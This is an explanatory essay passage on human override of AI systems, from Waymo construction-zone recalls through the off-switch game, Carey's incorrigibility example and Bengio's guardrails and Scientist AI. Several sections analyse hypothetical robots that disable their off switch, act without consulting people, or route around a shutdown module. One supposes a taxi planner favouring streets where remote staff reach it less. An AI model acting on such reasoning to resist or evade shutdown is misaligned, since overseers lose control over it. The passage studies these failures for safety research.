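It is unclear whether the cars registered any doubt in these incidents, and Claims Journal does not mention any question to remote staff. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on an earlier recall that also concerned motorway construction zones, gives more detail about the causes. In it, Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise signs closing a slip road and drove past them into planned roadworks. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active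 construction. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

These two causes affect deferral differently. A car that does not recognise a closure sign has no uncertainty about the sign that would trigger a request for help. If a car recognises the roadworks but treats some other hazard as more important, the problem is how it weights the possible outcomes, and more accurate probabilities would not correct that. It might not ask for help either, because it calculates that one action is clearly best.

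Waymo's remedy in June dealt with both causes. The company improved the software's recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, without waiting to be certain. And it allowed remote staff to do more once a car has entered one. This expanded the human role, which Waymo had reduced after the blackout. All the affected cars had the new software by the end of June, yet the eleven incidents in the autumn still happened. They may have had other causes, but the extra help from staff did not keep the cars out of the closed lanes.

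The hand-signal collision resembles the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. A car that stops obeying an officer because something blocks its view may likewise be losing information it had a moment before. The POMDP planners keep probabilities for things they cannot currently see, so they would still treat an officer seen two seconds ago as probably present. The public account of the collision does not explain how Waymo's software processed the signals, so the actual fault may have been different.

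Police officers who direct traffic or close a road also exercise human control over the car, from outside it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo car that tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind it. According to Rivers, the car briefly drove onto the hard shoulder before the police blocked that too. The officers could overrule the software only by physically blocking the car.

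Deferral gives control to the people the car consults, and these officers were not among them. It could still help with some of the problems Hogan lists, such as when someone who may or may not be a police officer waves a car through a red light. Remote staff could look at the images and give an opinion within seconds. But the car would first have to recognise that someone was giving it an order.

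## Does uncertainty make a machine accept being overridden?

Deferral covers only the decisions that a machine hands over to people. People may also need to overrule a machine that hasn't deferred and whose calculations favour carrying on. A car with a brake pedal gives way to the driver because its engineers built it to. But researchers who study more capable AI systems worry that such a system could calculate that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, and then act to prevent the shutdown. Some of them think the right kind of uncertainty would remove the incentive to do so.

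In the van example, the losses are fixed, so the software is uncertain only about the world. Suppose a passenger presses "stop" on an empty street. With fixed losses, the car can treat this only as evidence about the street, for example that the passenger has seen something. If its sensors rule that out, nothing in its calculations favours stopping. If the software is also uncertain about the losses, it can treat the press as evidence that stopping matters more to this passenger than the designers assumed, perhaps because she feels ill.

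Giving the software probabilities for the losses does not by itself make it accept being overridden. If the loss from braking is equally likely to be 5 or 15, and nothing the passenger does can change those odds, a planner that minimises expected loss behaves as if the loss were 10. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty about goals affects behaviour only if the machine can learn more about those goals. They treat a person's use of the off switch as a source of information about them.

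### Act, switch off or wait

Their game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much she would value a particular action. It can take the action without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and she knows which.

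| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best here, and with any other numbers it would still be at least as good as the alternatives. Let U be the action's worth. A person who judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, so neither can beat waiting in any single case, or on average:

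$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. This advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. If the action is sure to be worth 10, acting and waiting both yield 10, and acting would be better if waiting reduced that value at all.

The result also requires the person's choice to depend on what the action is worth. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield an average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

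The robot's calculation is the same whether it is unsure about her wishes or about facts she knows. But better sensors can settle many factual questions without her help, and the robot then has less reason to wait for her.

### When the person makes mistakes

People make mistakes, as the remote employee did when answering "No" about the school bus in Austin. Suppose the person stops good actions and allows bad ones at the same rate, e. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. It remains the best choice until e reaches about 0.43. Above that, the robot should switch itself off.

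If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.9, acting yields 7 and waiting yields 9 − 11e, so the robot does better by acting without her once e exceeds about 0.18.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

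A machine therefore has more reason to defer to a human when it is uncertain, and less when it is confident or the human is prone to error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

They also study a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

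$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices depend strongly on the action's worth. The second term is the robot's expected loss if somebody pressed the switch at random as often as she overrules it.

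*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for people with limited rationality: the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though. In the example with a probability of 0.9, the robot is unsure, but if the person errs 20% of the time, waiting yields 6.8 and acting yields 7, so the robot does better by acting.

Engineers could strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes an overly uncertain robot that keeps consulting the person and becomes too inefficient to help her. The game also assumes that waiting for the person's answer doesn't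 reduce the payoff. If waiting reduces it by 1 unit in the example with a probability of 0.9, the tolerable error rate falls from 0.18 to 0.09. If waiting reduces it by more than 2 units, acting is better even when the person never errs.

### A robot with the wrong goal or the wrong odds

The argument assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. If the robot is overconfident, it may take a harmful action without giving a person the chance to stop it. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to an action being good, when such actions are good only 60% of the time, and the person errs 5% of the time. By the robot's figures, acting yields 9.7 on average and waiting about 9.4, so it acts. In reality, acting yields −2 on average, and waiting would have yielded 5.3.

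*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the error is in the robot's goal. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the person advises, because both values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are greater than 1. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The outcome in every other case is worth at most 2, so the person would do better not to use the robot at all.

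Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot treats it as just more evidence about her wishes. If the engineers program the robot to obey the command regardless of its calculations, she can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot then yields a value of 1, and a faulty one is off before it does harm, so the expected value is 0.9.

Carey argues that making the robot uncertain about its own programming too is infeasible, because it would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and nobody can compute over all possible worlds and values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and that building one is an open problem. It instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts having that goal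 changed.

### Deference that fades

Nate Soares and others object that this kind of deference fades as the machine learns. A robot that has watched somebody for months may raise its probability from 0.6 to 0.99, which lowers the error rate it can tolerate from 43% to 2%.

The robot may also have a reason to delay listening to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn only from the person's decision. If there are other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so that waiting yields 4.6 in the first example. If the robot could instead read her old messages and work out with 95% accuracy whether the action is good, it would expect 5.3 from disabling the switch.

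The defence is that a well-informed machine should sometimes disobey. A passenger who tells a car to stop on a level crossing is better off if it drives clear first. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites research by Milli and colleagues showing that a machine that infers an imperfect person's preferences can serve that person better than one that follows instructions literally. But the paper also says that deference depends on calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person, and weakens if either is missing. The defence works when the machine's estimates are good, but people want an override mainly for when those estimates are bad. An overconfident machine cannot tell from its own confidence whether its estimates are good.

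### When the machine knows something the person does not

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a machine may not accept being overridden even by a perfectly rational person. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The code the assistant obtains is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which.

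| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected value is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code. The best policy therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and they share the same goal.

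The assistant could tell her which code it has. She would then allow only the two matching combinations, for an expected value of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait whenever it can communicate everything it has observed. If it can communicate only part of that, the best policy may have it defer less than if it could communicate nothing. Giving the person more information of her own can also reduce how much the assistant defers under the best policy.

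These results suggest that a more transparent machine may not be easier to overrule. Better information never lowers the value that the machine and the person can achieve together, but some of the gain may come from the machine consulting the person less. The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking the person carries no penalty, so it does not show how often this would happen in practice.

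### A stop control that does not depend on beliefs

Carey's remedy is a small, simple shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Ideally, engineers could verify its code. Similarly, a brake with a direct mechanical connection stops the car whether the software calculates a 2% or a 98% chance that the road is clear, and whatever loss it assigns to stopping. The EU also requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, however uncertain the system is.

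A system that plans far enough ahead could still avoid situations where the control works. When Carey gives the faulty robot a route around the place where the shutdown command applies, the robot takes it and the expected loss returns. A driverless taxi's planner might similarly learn to prefer streets with poor mobile coverage because remote staff delay it less there.

A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down instead of doing its job. Engineers could instead try to make the robot indifferent by setting the reward equal to what it would expect from continuing. Carey shows that a trivial advantage can then determine the robot's choice. For example, if it could gain slightly by using the button's parts for something else, it would avoid the button.

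A good stop control therefore has to meet several conditions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that people can safely turn the machine off, that the machine neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that it otherwise does its job well. Carey, following Soares and colleagues, adds that any system the machine builds should obey shutdown commands too.

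Some researchers try to meet these conditions by changing what the machine prefers. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a machine that has no preference about how long it runs, which would not need to be uncertain about its goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate objectives. It defines a working switch as one that turns the machine off if the machine waits and receives an "off" command, and it gives the machine a reason to keep the switch working.

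A stop control can also cause harm. Cutting power to the motor requires no perception, but it may leave a car stationary in a motorway lane. Pulling over is safer, but it again depends on the car's estimates of its surroundings, because the software has to find a safe place to stop. Somebody also has to use the control in time, which the Uber operator in Tempe did not do.

### Blocking actions that might be harmful

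In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI system's next action will cause harm. If the estimate is too high, the guardrail blocks the action without human intervention.

They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The majority may be wrong about a danger, but if the member who predicts the highest probability of harm considers an action safe enough, the member with the correct theory does too. Taking every theory equally seriously would block almost every action, so the guardrail uses only theories that remain plausible given the data.

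To find these, it ranks the theories by their probability after Bayes' rule has taken the data into account. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If T is the set of theories it keeps and τ* is the true one, then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in T} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every time if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

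Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and under them the probability that an action causes harm is 0.001, 0.05 and 0.6, respectively. The guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm is above 0.1.

| Method | Estimated probability of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all three theories | 0.017 | Allow |
| Most cautious plausible theory, α = 0.05 | 0.05 | Allow |
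| Most cautious plausible theory, α = 0.01 | 0.6 | Block |

The guarantee requires a very small α. If the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the designers accept a 5% chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.00005, which is small enough that a theory with very little support can block an action.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options to earn rewards. An unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. With large values, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear practical advantage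 over averaging.

The bound assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that the designers have specified what counts as harm, and that the software can compute the probabilities. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include how to limit excessive caution and how to prevent an agent from finding loopholes in a neural network's risk estimates. Relying on records of harm can also make the guardrail's estimates wrong. As long as nobody has tampered with the records, a theory that predicts recorded harm fits the data as well as one that predicts actual harm.

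*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a more general limit for language models that can produce any finite text. A guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. Some policies have no such algorithm, so a guard that blocks every output they forbid must also block infinitely many that they permit. A guardrail guaranteed only to keep the probability of harm low is consistent with this proof, but it will still make errors.

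### The Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the approach into a larger design called the Scientist AI. Its main component is a predictor that developers would train to estimate probabilities, never rewarding it for the real-world consequences of its answers. This is meant to leave the predictor with no goal that it could advance by understating a danger.

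Its guardrail withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding it. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm, so a limit that allows p to rise from 1% to 2% would also allow a rise from 30% to about 46%. The guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm and does not search for the most cautious plausible theory.

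The rule needs a safe default. A chatbot can usually withhold an answer safely, but a car at 70 mph has to keep steering. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was a dangerous default. Bengio and colleagues say a system that acts needs a cautious alternative to switch to.

Their main result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of harm too far despite the guardrail:

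$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can compute R or C directly.

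They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot might harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. They say the figure is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence. One misunderstanding about how vulnerable people write could cause thousands of errors at once.

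The theorem covers only hidden goals in the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, says the theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that act on the predictions. A predictor with no hidden goals can still underestimate a danger that is missing from its data.

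By late 2026 the Scientist AI was still in development. The paper leaves experiments to future work and sets out requirements for converting the training data, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
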